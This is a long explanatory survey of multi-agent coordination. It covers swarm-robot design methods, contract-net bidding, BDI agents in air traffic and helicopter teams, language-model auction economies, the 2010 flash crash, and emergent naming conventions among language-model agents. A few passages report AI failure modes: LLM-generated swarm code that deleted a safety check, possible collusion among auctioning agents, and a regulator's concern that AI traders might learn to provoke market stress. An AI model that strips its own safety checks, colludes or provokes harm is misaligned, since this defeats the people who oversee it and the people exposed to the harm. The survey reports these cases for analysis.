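Most tasks have no such proof, so designers often let a computer search for rules that score well in simulation. In neuro-evolution, each robot runs a neural network, and an algorithm repeatedly alters the best-scoring networks and tests the results. AutoMoDe searches a smaller space by combining ready-made behaviours, such as "move towards neighbours", with conditions for switching between them, such as "the floor is black".

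In *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design*, Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues (2021) compared nine versions of neuro-evolution with Chocolate, a version of AutoMoDe that has six behaviours and six conditions. The five tasks included gathering on one of two black patches and making round trips between food and a nest. Every method had 200,000 simulation runs for each design and produced ten designs per task, which the team tested on 20 real robots. As a baseline, they also tested robots that wandered at random.

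| Method | In simulation | On real robots |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved networks | About as good as Chocolate, sometimes better | Only marginally better than random wandering |
| Chocolate | Good | A smaller loss, and significantly better than the evolved networks |
| Random wandering | Poor | Almost unchanged |

Differences between simulation and reality caused these losses. Simulated robots slid along walls and past each other, while real ones got stuck and formed clusters. The simulator also treated all robots as identical, but real sensors and motors vary slightly, so orderly circular paths became irregular. Both problems were worse in crowded areas.

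Hasselmann and colleagues argue that the evolved networks had overfitted, meaning that they depended on details of the simulator that do not hold in reality. Chocolate could exploit fewer such details because it had only a few modules to combine. A poor simulator cannot be the whole explanation, because random wandering looked much the same in simulation and in reality. A stronger search would probably not have helped, since the more advanced evolutionary algorithms did no better than the simplest one. *Simulate Less, Expect More* (2023) instead makes the simulated robots less capable than the real ones, so that a design cannot rely on abilities the hardware lacks.

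### Language models that write the robots' program

A language model can also write the robots' rules as ordinary code, which people can read and which takes little computation to run. In *GenSwarm* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025), several language-model agents turn a written instruction into a program. One lists the constraints, such as a minimum distance between robots, while others write and check the functions. Another model reviews a video of the simulation and suggests corrections. Writing the code for a task in which robots surround a moving target took about six minutes.

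GenSwarm succeeded in 81% of 1,000 simulated trials across ten tasks using OpenAI's o1-mini, a 2024 model. Newer models would probably do better. However, Ji and colleagues give no success rate for real robots. A motion-capture system sent each robot information about what was near it, so the robots did not have to sense their surroundings themselves. Some of the generated functions, such as the one that assigns each robot its place around the target, run on a central station.

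Other systems change the program while the swarm is working. In *Online automatic code generation for robot swarms* (2025), a robot in a stuck swarm requests better code from a language model and sends the result to its neighbours. The tests were one demonstration with six real robots and 20 simulated runs with 34. In one case the new code removed the check for stuck robots, and the swarm left some of them behind. A TERMES robot cannot lose a safety check this way because its program never changes.

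*CommandSwarm* (2026) limits the model instead. It tests eleven small language models that turn commands into behaviour trees, structured plans of actions and conditions. A safety filter screens each command before it reaches the model. Software then checks the plan's format and accepts only actions on a permitted list. Like Chocolate's modules, the list narrows which plans are possible, but permitted actions can still combine badly, and no proof covers the combinations.

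### What the guarantee costs

TERMES gets its guarantee by restricting the robots, the goal and the site. The robots do not remember which parts of the structure are complete, so many carry bricks down finished branches. In Petersen's simulations of a 341-brick structure with many joining paths, independent robots took about twice the optimal time to complete the first half, and progress slowed further after about 60% completion. On a single path, a central controller would have offered no advantage.

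The goal is fixed once work starts, and a different structure needs a new map. The site must have a smooth, level, black floor, steady light and little noise. The proof does not cover cases where a rock or a broken robot is in the way. In a separate trial, Petersen gave one robot the task of reaching a white surface behind a wall of unknown height, without a map. It built a way up in 23 minutes, though success was not guaranteed.

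Petersen suggests that cheap independent robots could do most of the building, with a supervisor directing them during the last part, where they waste the most effort. According to *Self-organizing robots* (2014), Nagpal also thought the best system might fall between central and decentralised control.

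## Software agents that bid for tasks and keep commitments

TERMES robots waste effort partly because they cannot tell each other when a branch is finished. Software agents can easily send messages, so they can agree in advance which of them will do each task. They then have to decide how long to keep a task when circumstances change, and whom to tell when they give it up.

### The contract net

Reid Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, proposed that computers in a network hand out work roughly as businesses do. A computer that has a task to give away is its manager, and the one that carries it out is the contractor. These roles belong to the task rather than the machine, so a computer can manage one job while working on another. Each contract goes through four steps:

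1. Announcement: the manager broadcasts a short description of the task, the conditions a bidder must meet, the information a bid must contain, and a deadline.
2. Bid: an idle computer that meets the conditions ranks the announcements it has received and bids on the one it prefers. The bid is binding.
3. Award: the manager ranks the bids and gives the task to the best bidder. If a satisfactory bid comes in early, it can award the task without waiting for the deadline.
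4. Report: the contractor sends back the result, with interim reports if the manager wants them.

A contractor can also split its task and announce the parts, which makes it a manager in turn.

Smith simulated a network that tracks vehicles. Some computers, the managers, had plenty of processing power but no sensors, and others had sensors but little processing power. A manager needed sensors of several types spread across its area, while a sensor computer looked for the nearest manager, to avoid communication problems. Each sensor computer therefore waited until just before the nearest manager's deadline, then sent a bid giving its position and a list of its sensors. The manager chose a set of bidders that covered the area. No central computer matched managers with sensor computers.

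The protocol handles breakdowns well. If a contractor fails, its manager can detect this and announce the task again. A new computer can join just by listening for announcements and bidding. If nobody bids, the manager can request immediate replies on whether the other computers are busy, ineligible or giving priority to other work. It can then use the replies to decide whether to wait or relax the conditions.

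### When the best bid gives the wrong result

The protocol's main weakness is that it awards one task at a time. Suppose there are two urgent tasks and two agents, each agent can do only one task at a time, and agents bid their cost of doing the work.

| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Agent 2 | 3 | 10 |

The manager of task A announces it first. Agent 1 bids 2, agent 2 bids 3, and agent 1 wins with the lower bid. When the announcement for task B arrives, agent 1 is busy, so agent 2 gets the task with a bid of 10. The winning bids total 12. If agent 2 had taken A and agent 1 had taken B, the total would have been 3 + 4 = 7.

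A's manager chose correctly from the bids it had. Choosing agent 1 saved 1 on task A but added 6 to the cost of task B, and no bid contained that information. Even if both announcements had arrived together, agent 1 would have preferred A because it has the lower cost for that agent. Announcing B first would have produced the best split, so the outcome depends on the order. Smith recommends the protocol for problems that divide into relatively independent subtasks. These two are not independent, because both need agent 1.

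Later protocols fix this in two main ways. In a combinatorial auction, agents bid on several tasks at once, singly or in combination, and an algorithm looks for the cheapest set of bids that covers every task. Here it would find the split that costs 7, but with 20 tasks there are already more than a million possible combinations. The other fix, which Tuomas Sandholm developed in the 1990s, lets agents exchange tasks after the award. If agents 1 and 2 swap, agent 1's costs rise by 2 and agent 2's fall by 7, so both gain if agent 2 pays agent 1 any amount between 2 and 7. A swap helps only if the agents have not yet done much of the work.

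### Beliefs, desires and intentions

An agent that has taken on a job has to decide how often to check whether the job is still worth doing. An ideal agent would work out the best action at every moment. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) point out that real agents need time for this, and the longer they deliberate, the more likely the world is to change and undermine their assumptions. The philosopher Michael Bratman had argued that people deal with this by forming intentions, which settle a question so that they can act and ignore conflicting options.

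Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, turned this theory into a design for software. An agent's beliefs are its information about the likely state of the world. Its desires are its objectives, which may conflict with one another. Its intentions are the courses of action it has chosen. The program repeats a cycle:

1. Update beliefs from new events.
2. Generate options by finding plans that fit those events and the current situation.
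3. Commit to one or more of the options, which become intentions.
4. Execute the next step of an intention.
5. Reconsider, dropping any intention that the agent has achieved or now believes impossible.

In theory, an agent could derive its options by logical proof, but a proof can take an unlimited amount of time. Rao and Georgeff's working systems therefore use a library of plans that people wrote in advance. Each plan lists the event that triggers it and the conditions it needs.

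The designer also chooses how firmly the agent commits. A blindly committed agent refuses any change in its beliefs or desires that would conflict with its intention. A single-minded agent accepts new beliefs and gives up the intention if they show it cannot succeed. An open-minded agent also gives up an intention when its desires change. Rao and Georgeff do not recommend any one of these for every use.

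### Landing aircraft at Sydney

*The OASIS Air Traffic Management System* (Ljungberg and Lucas, 1992) describes a prototype for Sydney airport. It was designed to help the Flow Director, the controller who puts arriving aircraft in order and tells pilots to change speed, circle or take a different path. Each aircraft has its own agent, which predicts when the aircraft can land, plans how to meet its assigned time and monitors its progress. Five other agents handle matters that concern all the aircraft. One of them, the sequencer, sets the landing order, and another estimates the wind from the aircraft agents' observations. The agents communicate only by messages.

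In one example, three aircraft could land at 01:01, 01:02 and 01:03, but the runway needs three minutes between landings. The sequencer brings the first forward to 01:00 and assigns the others 01:03 and 01:06, for a total delay of four minutes. Leaving the first at 01:01 would have raised the total to six minutes.

The second aircraft's agent now has to lose one minute. It rules out circling, which normally takes at least four minutes, and offers the Flow Director a choice between a path 7.5 nautical miles longer and a descent at 280 knots instead of 300. The Flow Director chooses the slower descent. When the aircraft passes a radio beacon a minute late, its agent updates its beliefs and finds that the plan will no longer work. It keeps the intention to land at 01:03, so it raises the speed back to 300 knots. If the aircraft had been too late for this to work, the agent would have asked the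 sequencer for a new time, and the third aircraft would have had to land later too.

Rao and Georgeff describe the sequencer as single-minded. It keeps to a schedule until all the aircraft have landed or it believes the next one cannot land on time. It does not recalculate when the wind changes if every aircraft can still land as planned. This saves computing time and spares pilots repeated new instructions, though the sequencer may miss a better order.

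In 1992 OASIS could handle simulated peak traffic of 65 arrivals in three and a half hours. By 1995 it was in trials at the airport with live radar data, running up to 70 or 80 agents at once. One agent calculates the landing order, so the order is not emergent. The advantage of using many agents was robustness. According to Ljungberg and Lucas, if one aircraft's agent fails, the others keep working.

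### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

Researchers used Tileworld to test how firmly an agent should keep its commitments. In this simulated grid, an agent moves tiles into holes while avoiding obstacles. Objects appear and disappear as the agent works, and the experimenter controls how fast. *Introducing the Tileworld* presented the program as a way to compare reasoning strategies in different environments.

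Kinny and Georgeff's *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991) used a simplified version of Tileworld to compare bold agents, which finish their current plan before thinking again, with cautious agents, which reconsider at every opportunity. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious agents spent time checking plans that were usually still sound. Cautious agents did better when the world changed quickly, because they noticed when a hole had disappeared or a better one had opened.

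A later experiment by Pollack, reported in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, only partly supported this result. It used a richer Tileworld in which agents also had to refuel and could score more by matching a tile's shape to the hole. Each combination of 14 degrees of commitment and 11 speeds at which the world changed was run 51 times. The most committed agent scored higher than the least committed one at every speed, although the difference was not statistically significant at the slowest and fastest speeds. Commitment helped most at medium speeds, because agents in a slow world had time to think anyway and both agents failed at nearly everything in the fastest one.

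A difference in design may explain the disagreement. Pollack's committed agents ignored options that conflicted with their plans unless those options were important enough, so they could respond to a major change without reconsidering their plans after every minor one. A designer who does not know how fast the world will change would probably do better with this kind of agent than with a purely bold or purely cautious one.

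### Helicopter teams and the duty to inform

An agent in a team can have a good reason to drop a plan and still leave its teammates in trouble. Tambe, in *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (1997), describes simulated attack helicopters for military training, each with its own pilot agent, in companies of up to eight. At first, programmers wrote a separate coordination rule for each situation they foresaw. For example, a scout that had checked the battle position would report to those waiting behind. This worked with two or three helicopters, but larger teams failed in many ways during exercises in 1995 and 1996:

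- A commander broke off an engagement and flew home alone, leaving the company at the battle position.
- A scout crashed into a hillside, and the rest of the company waited indefinitely for its report.
- One pilot agent processed its orders first and set off while the others were still at base.
- One helicopter destroyed an enemy vehicle but did not report this, so the company planned an unnecessary detour around it.

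Tambe's group first added a new rule for each failure. But they could write each rule only after seeing the failure, and could not easily reuse the rules elsewhere.

The better solution came from Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque's theory of joint intentions. In their example, drivers in ordinary traffic coordinate by obeying signs, but drivers in a convoy also share a goal and cooperate to reach it. A team is jointly committed to a goal if its members all believe they have not yet achieved it, want to achieve it, and know that each of them will keep to it until everyone knows that it is achieved, impossible or irrelevant. A member that privately discovers that one of these conditions holds can stop pursuing the goal, but its duty to inform requires it to make sure the others know.

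Tambe built the theory into STEAM, a set of about 300 general rules that agents use alongside their knowledge of a particular job. Before a team activity starts, the leader broadcasts a request and each member confirms, so no helicopter leaves early. An agent can end a team activity only by updating the team's shared beliefs, which normally means sending a message. The commander in the first failure would have had to announce the end of the engagement before going home. The message can also include details the others need for their next step. For instance, an agent that sees tanks on the route reports their position along with the need to abandon the flight plan.

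The crashed scout cannot fulfil its duty to inform, so STEAM also records which roles an activity depends on. If the company needs a scout and sees that its only one has been destroyed, the agents look for a capable replacement whose current role is not critical. If they find none, they agree to abandon the mission.

Reporting everything would overload the radio and could reveal the team's position to an enemy. STEAM weighs the cost of a message, `C_c`, against the expected cost of silence. If `τ` is the probability that the others do not already know a fact, and `C_mt` is the penalty if the team then acts inconsistently, an agent sends the message when

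`τ × C_mt > C_c`

Suppose sending a message carries a penalty of 2 and there is a 10% chance that the others have missed something. If the penalty for missing a waypoint is 5, the expected loss is 0.5, so the agent stays silent. If the penalty for missing a tank is 50, the expected loss is 5, so the agent sends a warning. STEAM uses rough values such as "low" and "high", and programmers have to supply the penalties for each job.

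Tambe used the same STEAM rules for a transport mission with up to 16 agents and for simulated football. This avoided rewriting the coordination each time, but the designer still had to define the team activities and the conditions that end them. When agents disagree, they follow the leader's choice because STEAM does not let them negotiate.

### Language models that bid for the right to act

Many teams of language models have a lead agent that assigns the work. In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) replaced the lead agent with an auction. Their design builds on Eric Baum's Hayek machine of the 1990s, in which simple rules competed for money. Here, all agents run the same language model, whose parameters never change. The agents differ only in their prompts, bids and wealth.

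At each step, every agent's first prompt asks the model whether the agent should act in the current situation. Among those that answer yes, the agent with the highest bid acts, following its second prompt. It pays its bid `b` to the agent that acted before it and collects any reward `r` from the task:

`winner's wealth = old wealth − b + r`

`previous winner's wealth = old wealth + b`

The first agent to act pays "the house". Suppose a planner, an executor and a verifier act in turn, with bids of 2, 3 and 4, and the correct answer earns 10.

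| Agent | Pays | Receives | Change in wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 2 | 3 from the executor | +1 |
| Executor | 3 | 4 from the verifier | +1 |
| Verifier | 4 | 10 from the task | +6 |

If the answer is wrong, the verifier loses 4 while the other two still gain 1 each. Repeated failures will bankrupt the verifier. If no other agent then pays to continue from the executor's work, the executor also starts to lose money. Over many tasks, credit and blame pass back along the chain, although the reward is the only outside signal.

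Agents also pay a periodic rent. The system deletes those that run out of money and replaces them with altered copies of rich agents and corrected versions of failed ones. It sets each new agent's bid slightly above the highest rival bid, which guarantees the agent one trial, and the bid never changes after that. Agents that bid more than their work earns go bankrupt, while copies of profitable agents enter with higher bids, so the surviving bids move towards the value of the work.

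Qi and colleagues also tried letting the language models choose their own bids, but fixed bids worked best. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) identifies one difficulty with learned bids. When competition increases, an agent needs to bid more, but a higher bid that still loses earns nothing. Agents trained with a standard learning algorithm respond by bidding less, so they systematically bid too low as the market matures.

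Qi and colleagues tested the economy on five kinds of task. They limited each agent, for instance to one tool or to short outputs averaging 128 tokens (word fragments). Lower numbers are better for the last two tasks in the table.

| Task | Economy of Minds | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (Llama-3.1-8B) | 43.9% mean, 57.0% best run | 51.9%, one unrestricted agent |
| Financial research | 52.5% mean, 65.0% best run | 45.0%, one unrestricted agent |
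| Scientific research | 8.5% mean, 20.0% best run | 1.8% mean, 5.0% best run, self-improving agents with full access to the task |
| Mapping computations onto a chip (energy × delay) | 39.3 | 43.1, one unrestricted agent |
| Cost of moving data between systems | 673 mean, 657 best run | 930, an evolutionary coding agent |

In mathematics, training greatly improved the group's average score, but it remained below that of one unrestricted agent. The rise that Qi and colleagues emphasise, from 15.9% before training to 57.0%, uses the score from the best run. *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026), an article from the Harvard institute behind the work, repeats the comparison of 57.0% with 51.9%. In financial and scientific research, the economy did better on average.

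The auction may matter less than the turnover of agents. In financial research, removing the auction lowered the mean from 52.5% to 48.0%, while removing corrected versions of failed agents lowered it to 26.0% and removing copies of successful ones lowered it to 33.5%. The groups were small, with 10 to 17 agents. John reports that the team still plans to compare them with single models given the same amount of computing.

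Some of the group's behaviour looks emergent. When Qi and colleagues added an agent with access to every financial tool, it multiplied briefly and then shrank to a single copy, while the number of specialists grew. In the chip task, the best solutions repeatedly used the same efficient way of storing partial results, which nobody had put in the prompts or rewarded directly. But engineers already knew this technique, so the language model may have learned it from its training text.

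Agents' learned behaviour also depends on what the market rewards. In *Cost-Effective Communication* (2025), agents bid for the right to speak and learned to stay silent more often when the group's budget was small. In *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), models competed for paid work in a simulated labour market. The open model GPT-OSS-120B gained the largest market share by underbidding the others, while Gemini-2.5 spent 13% of its rounds on training to build a reputation.

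Bankruptcy gives Economy of Minds some protection against agents that bid high and contribute little, but less against collusion. Payments between colluding agents cancel out, so a cartel can survive, and even become a monopoly, as long as it does not lose money overall to agents outside it.

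## Trading programs in the crash of 6 May 2010

Economy of Minds is a market that one team designed for one purpose, whereas the programs that trade on a public exchange belong to thousands of separate owners, and nobody designs the group. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US shares lost hundreds of billions of dollars in value within minutes and regained most of it almost as quickly. No economic or company news explained the fall, now called the flash crash.

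### The agents and what they can see

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. One contract was worth about $55,000, and all trading in it took place on a single electronic exchange in Chicago. Three kinds of program mattered most:

- Execution programs split a large order into small pieces. That day the fund company Waddell & Reed used one to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge for shares it held. The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.
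- High-frequency traders buy and sell all day but hold few contracts at any moment, because a large holding loses money if the price moves the wrong way.
- Arbitrage programs link markets. If the E-mini becomes cheaper than SPY, a fund that tracks the same index, they buy the E-mini and sell SPY until the two prices agree again.

These agents don't send each other messages. The exchange shows everyone the latest prices, the volume traded and the orders waiting at the ten nearest price levels on each side, without naming the traders. Each trade changes what the other programs see, much as a termite's work on the nest prompts the next termite. The volume figure doesn't distinguish between a sale to a pension fund that will keep the contract and a sale to a fast trader who will resell it a second later.

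Owners keep their trading programs secret. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) point out in *The Flash Crash* that analysts still lack the specifications of the algorithms that ran that day, so outsiders have to infer the programs' rules from the trades.

### From 2:32 to 3:08

The standard account is a joint report by the staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It came out on 30 September 2010, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

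Prices had been falling all day and buyers were scarce when the sell program started at 2:32 p.m. Eastern time. At first, fast traders, long-term investors and arbitrage programs bought what it sold. The arbitrage programs sold SPY or individual shares at the same time, which spread the selling from Chicago to the stock market.

The steep part of the fall began at about 2:41. Fast traders had stopped adding to their holdings and were reselling contracts to each other, which the regulators compared to a game of hot potato. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all trading, yet together they bought only about 200 more than they sold. By 2:45:28, buy orders in the E-mini had fallen to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of that morning's level.

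At that moment a safeguard at the exchange stopped trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, and an auction then set a new starting price. The E-mini had lost nearly 5% in three and a half minutes. It stabilised when trading resumed, and by 3:08 it was close to its earlier level.

Many individual shares fell further, because sell orders kept arriving after buyers had run out. Some of these orders came from small investors who had left instructions to sell if the price fell to a certain level. Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, and was back at $39.51 a minute later. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level.

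### How selling led to more selling

To see how the rules can combine, suppose 10,000 contracts change hands each minute without the sell program. The program sells 9% of the previous minute's volume, and the only traders willing to buy at the current price are fast traders, who together will hold at most 4,000 contracts. Until they reach that limit, each contract the program sells changes hands five times in the same minute. After that, they must resell whatever they buy, and each contract changes hands 15 times.

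| Minute | Program sells | Times each contract changes hands | Total volume | Fast traders hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 5 | 14,500 | 900 |
| 2 | 1,305 | 5 | 16,525 | 2,205 |
| 3 | 1,487 | 5 | 17,436 | 3,692 |
| 4 | 1,569 | 15 | 33,539 | 4,000 (full) |
| 5 | 3,019 | 15 | 55,278 | 4,000 |
| 6 | 4,975 | 15 | 84,625 | 4,000 |

If m is the number of times each contract changes hands, the volume V follows

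`V(t+1) = 10,000 + 0.09 × m × V(t)`

With m at 5 trades per contract, each extra contract of volume leads to only 0.45 more in the next minute, so volume would level off at about 18,200 contracts a minute. With m at 15, each extra contract leads to 1.35 more, and volume would grow without limit. The threshold is about 11 trades per contract, where 0.09 × m equals 1.

The inventory limit therefore turns the main buyers into sellers, so the price has to fall until someone else wants to buy. It also raises the volume, which makes the sell program sell more, because its rule uses volume as a measure of how much the market can absorb. Either rule would be fairly safe without the other. If the program had had a minimum price, it would have stopped selling early in the decline.

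### What the trade records show

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) used the exchange's confidential record of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, including the accounts on both sides. They sorted more than 15,000 accounts by behaviour. They classed accounts that traded often but stayed close to a fixed position as intermediaries, and the 16 busiest of these as high-frequency traders. They chose these 16 using data from the three days before the crash, so the accounts' behaviour during it could not affect the choice.

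The fast traders accounted for about 34% of trading on ordinary days, but their combined holdings never exceeded roughly 4,000 contracts. The slower intermediaries, whom the study calls market makers, never held more than 1,500. During the fall, long-term sellers sold about 34,000 contracts more than long-term buyers bought. Other traders bought most of the difference. They probably included many arbitrageurs, since arbitrageurs could sell shares at the same time.

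Kirilenko and colleagues' main finding was that the fast traders behaved as they usually did. The researchers compared each second's change in these traders' holdings with price changes in that second and the previous 20. On ordinary days, the fast traders tended to buy as prices rose and sell as they fell. Only one part of this relationship changed significantly during the crash, whereas the market makers' pattern clearly shifted. Shortly before the pause, the fast traders sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, while the market makers kept theirs until after the pause.

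Fast traders ordinarily traded just before the price moved. On the three earlier days, they made about 34% of all purchases that took up a waiting sell order. Their share was 58% of the last 100 contracts sold before the lowest asking price rose, and 15% of the first 100 sold at the new price. They bought what was left at the old price and then mostly stopped. When prices fell, they sold in the same way, and the pattern was similar on the day of the crash.

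The crash can therefore be explained without assuming that the programs malfunctioned or traded abnormally. It was emergent behaviour, and observing these traders on 5 May, the day before, would not have revealed it. The finding is limited because the records contain only completed trades, so they do not show how many buy orders the fast traders cancelled as prices fell.

Kirilenko and colleagues cite a 2008 model by Huang and Wang in which a sudden excess of sell orders overwhelms the market makers and causes a crash without any bad news. The model explains why such a crash can happen, but it could not have predicted the date of this one.

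### The dispute over the cause

The regulators blamed the sell program, combined with a nervous market that had few buyers. Aldrich and colleagues studied every visible E-mini order to the millisecond and found this account consistent with the data. In their simulation, the risk of a crash depends on the ratio of fast traders to long-term investors. But the sell program still had about 40,000 contracts to sell when trading resumed, yet prices rose, so its selling was evidently not enough to cause a crash under all conditions.

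In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with spoofing, which means placing orders to mislead other traders and cancelling them before they are filled. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), Sarao's program typically kept four to six very large sell orders at least three price steps from the best offer and moved them with the market. On the day of the crash it changed its orders more than 81,000 times, and only 81 contracts from those orders traded. The orders made up 20–29% of all waiting sell orders.

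Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 and admitted contributing to the imbalance between buy and sell orders. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reports that he was sentenced to one year's home detention after "extraordinary cooperation" with the government. The 2010 investigation had missed his spoofing. Its supervisor, James Moser, explained in Treasury & Risk's *Trading Abuses Go Unpunished* (2015) that investigators had the whole order book but did not look for it.

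Sarao's plea establishes that his orders were deceptive, but not that they caused the crash. His program cancelled them at 2:40, just before the steepest fall, and he manipulated prices on at least 11 other days without a comparable crash. Aldrich and colleagues found almost no relationship between orders so far from the current price and later price movements, and call it "highly unlikely" that Sarao's orders caused the crash. They cannot rule out that some programs treated the distant orders as a warning and withdrew from the market.

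Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash* argues for a third explanation, that arbitrage between markets broke down and left a large seller in Chicago with only the buyers there. Yueshen's article for INSEAD Knowledge, *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, reports that prices on different exchanges drifted apart before the crash, and that the shares whose prices diverged first also crashed first. At the widest gap, sellers were offering the E-mini for over 1% less than buyers were bidding for SPY. Working arbitrage programs would have closed that gap at once. Yueshen estimates that the breakdown cost the large seller between $98.6 million and $229.8 million.

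In terms of the flocking models, the network lost its links just when the group needed them. Yueshen suggests that a measure of price differences between exchanges could give three to ten minutes' warning of a crash. The paper calls its evidence "suggestive", and a signal found by studying one crash afterwards may give many false alarms.

The three explanations are compatible, since a large sale, a shortage of buyers and a broken link could each have been necessary for the crash. Nobody can rerun that afternoon without one of them, so the causes are harder to establish than in a simulated flock, where researchers can remove a rule and run the simulation again.

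### Pauses and price bands

The five-second pause was the only thing that seemed to help, and regulators built on it. A pause stops new trading volume from prompting the sell program to sell more, and it gives buyers time to return. However, the recovery may have had another cause. Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of SPY trades reached the market increasingly late as prices fell. Shortly after the pause, the delay reached 90 seconds and the system began to label these trades as late. Recovery followed immediately, so traders may have returned because they could trust the data again. Aldrich and colleagues describe this explanation as preliminary.

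From June 2010, exchanges paused trading in any S&P 500 share for five minutes if its price had moved 10% in the previous five, according to PLANSPONSOR. This rule took effect only after an extreme trade, so in 2012 the SEC approved a replacement, called limit up-limit down, which blocks trades outside a moving price band. WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules* gives the width as 5% for large companies and some heavily traded funds and 10% for other securities, with both doubled around the opening and close. If a share has averaged $40 over the last five minutes, a 5% band runs from $38 to $42. Accenture could not have fallen to one cent in three minutes under this rule. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that security pauses.

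The bands were severely tested on 24 August 2015, when markets opened sharply lower. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that other safeguards kept almost half of the shares held by exchange-traded funds from starting to trade on time in New York. Without those prices it was hard to tell what the funds were worth, and many fund prices dropped quickly. The bands set off 1,278 pauses that day, of which 1,058 were in 327 funds and similar products, an average of more than three each.

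A safeguard that protected individual shares had therefore helped to break the link between share prices and fund prices, as the loss of arbitrage may have done in 2010. Missing prices cannot fully explain the volatility, since a large fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 was also volatile even though all Nasdaq shares had opened on time. About 80% of exchange-traded products had no trading pause.

Exchanges later changed how trading restarts. Markets Media reports that one amendment makes price bands consistent across exchanges after a pause, which should reduce repeated pauses in the same security. The SEC made the system of price bands and pauses permanent in April 2019 (*Joint Industry Plan*, 2019).

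### Official concern about AI traders that act alike

The fast traders of 2010 had different owners, but they all needed to keep their holdings small, and this was enough to make them sell at the same time. In *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that advanced AI trading strategies could lead firms to take increasingly similar positions and react in the same way under stress, which would amplify a shock. It also considered the possibility that a program could learn that market stress is profitable and act to cause it.

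The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, reported in October 2025 that most authorities were still at an early stage in monitoring the use of AI, partly because they lacked data. The Bank's warning describes a hypothetical risk, but the mechanism is plausible. If many firms use the same language model, its copies may make the same choice in response to the same news. If they all sold, price bands would slow the fall in prices but would not supply any buyers. Testing each program separately would probably fail to reveal the danger, because the fast traders mostly kept to their usual pattern even during the 2010 crash.

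## Language models that settle on a shared name

Copies of a language model can converge on one choice even when they have no news to react to and nothing favours either option. Researchers study this with the naming game, in which agents try to pick the same name for something. Agents cannot average names the way a flock averages headings, so one name has to displace the others. The winning name is a convention, a choice that agents keep making because the others make it, even though another would have worked just as well.

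### How the naming game works

In the classic version, agents follow fixed rules. A speaker says a word from its list. If the hearer has the word too, both delete every other word, and if not, the hearer adds it. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, put a language model in place of these rules. Each game has five steps:

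1. The program picks two agents at random from the group.
2. Each agent's prompt gives the rules, the permitted names in random order, and a record of its last five games.
3. Both agents choose a name at the same time.
4. If the names match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
5. Each agent's memory stores both choices and the score, and drops the oldest game once it is full.

The model's task is to pick the name "Player 1" should choose to collect the most points. The prompt contains no mention of a group or of changing partners, so nothing in it rewards agreement beyond the pair. The model gives its choice before its reasons, so the wording of the reasons cannot influence the choice.

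Flint Ashery and colleagues ran this experiment with four models from Meta and Anthropic, using groups of 24 agents that chose names from a set of ten letters. All four models produced group-wide conventions. Most early games failed. For a while several letters were about equally common, and then one quickly took over. Groups of 200 also settled on one name, in about as many games per agent as groups of 24.

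### Unbiased agents, biased groups

Groups settled on some letters more often than others, which would not be expected if all the letters were equally good. With only two names, Q and M, single agents with an empty memory had no significant preference. Llama 3 chose M slightly less than half the time, in 2,435 of 5,000 first moves. Yet in 40 runs, groups of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 agents settled on M every time. Llama 2 groups did so 36 times and Claude 3.5 Sonnet groups 26 times.

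Flint Ashery and colleagues traced the cause in Llama 3.1 by looking at an agent's first three games:

- In the first game, the agent chose M 50.8% of the time, which is not significantly different from half.
- In the second, it almost always repeated a name that had just matched (99.4%) and almost always switched after a mismatch (97.3%). Overall it chose M 48.7% of the time, still not a significant preference.
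- In the third, it stopped treating the names alike. An agent that had failed twice, and whose last partner had said M, chose M 85% of the time. In the mirror-image case, where the last partner had said Q, it chose Q only 45% of the time. The overall share of M rose to 56.3%.

From then on, agents met M more often in successful games, so they chose it even more often. A tester who examined only new agents would have found no bias, and one who stopped at the second game might have expected the group to settle on Q.

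The bias does not seem to require the extra training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. The raw version of Llama 3.1 had no initial preference between two random strings, but was already biased towards one of them by the second game.

### How many committed agents overturn a convention

A committed minority is a few agents that never change their choice and may lead the rest to adopt it. To test how firmly a convention holds, Flint Ashery and colleagues started with groups whose agents had seen only one of two names, then added agents that always used the other. They counted how many of these added agents it took to make the whole group switch.

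| Model | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 6 of 48 (13%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10 of 24 (42%) | None |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

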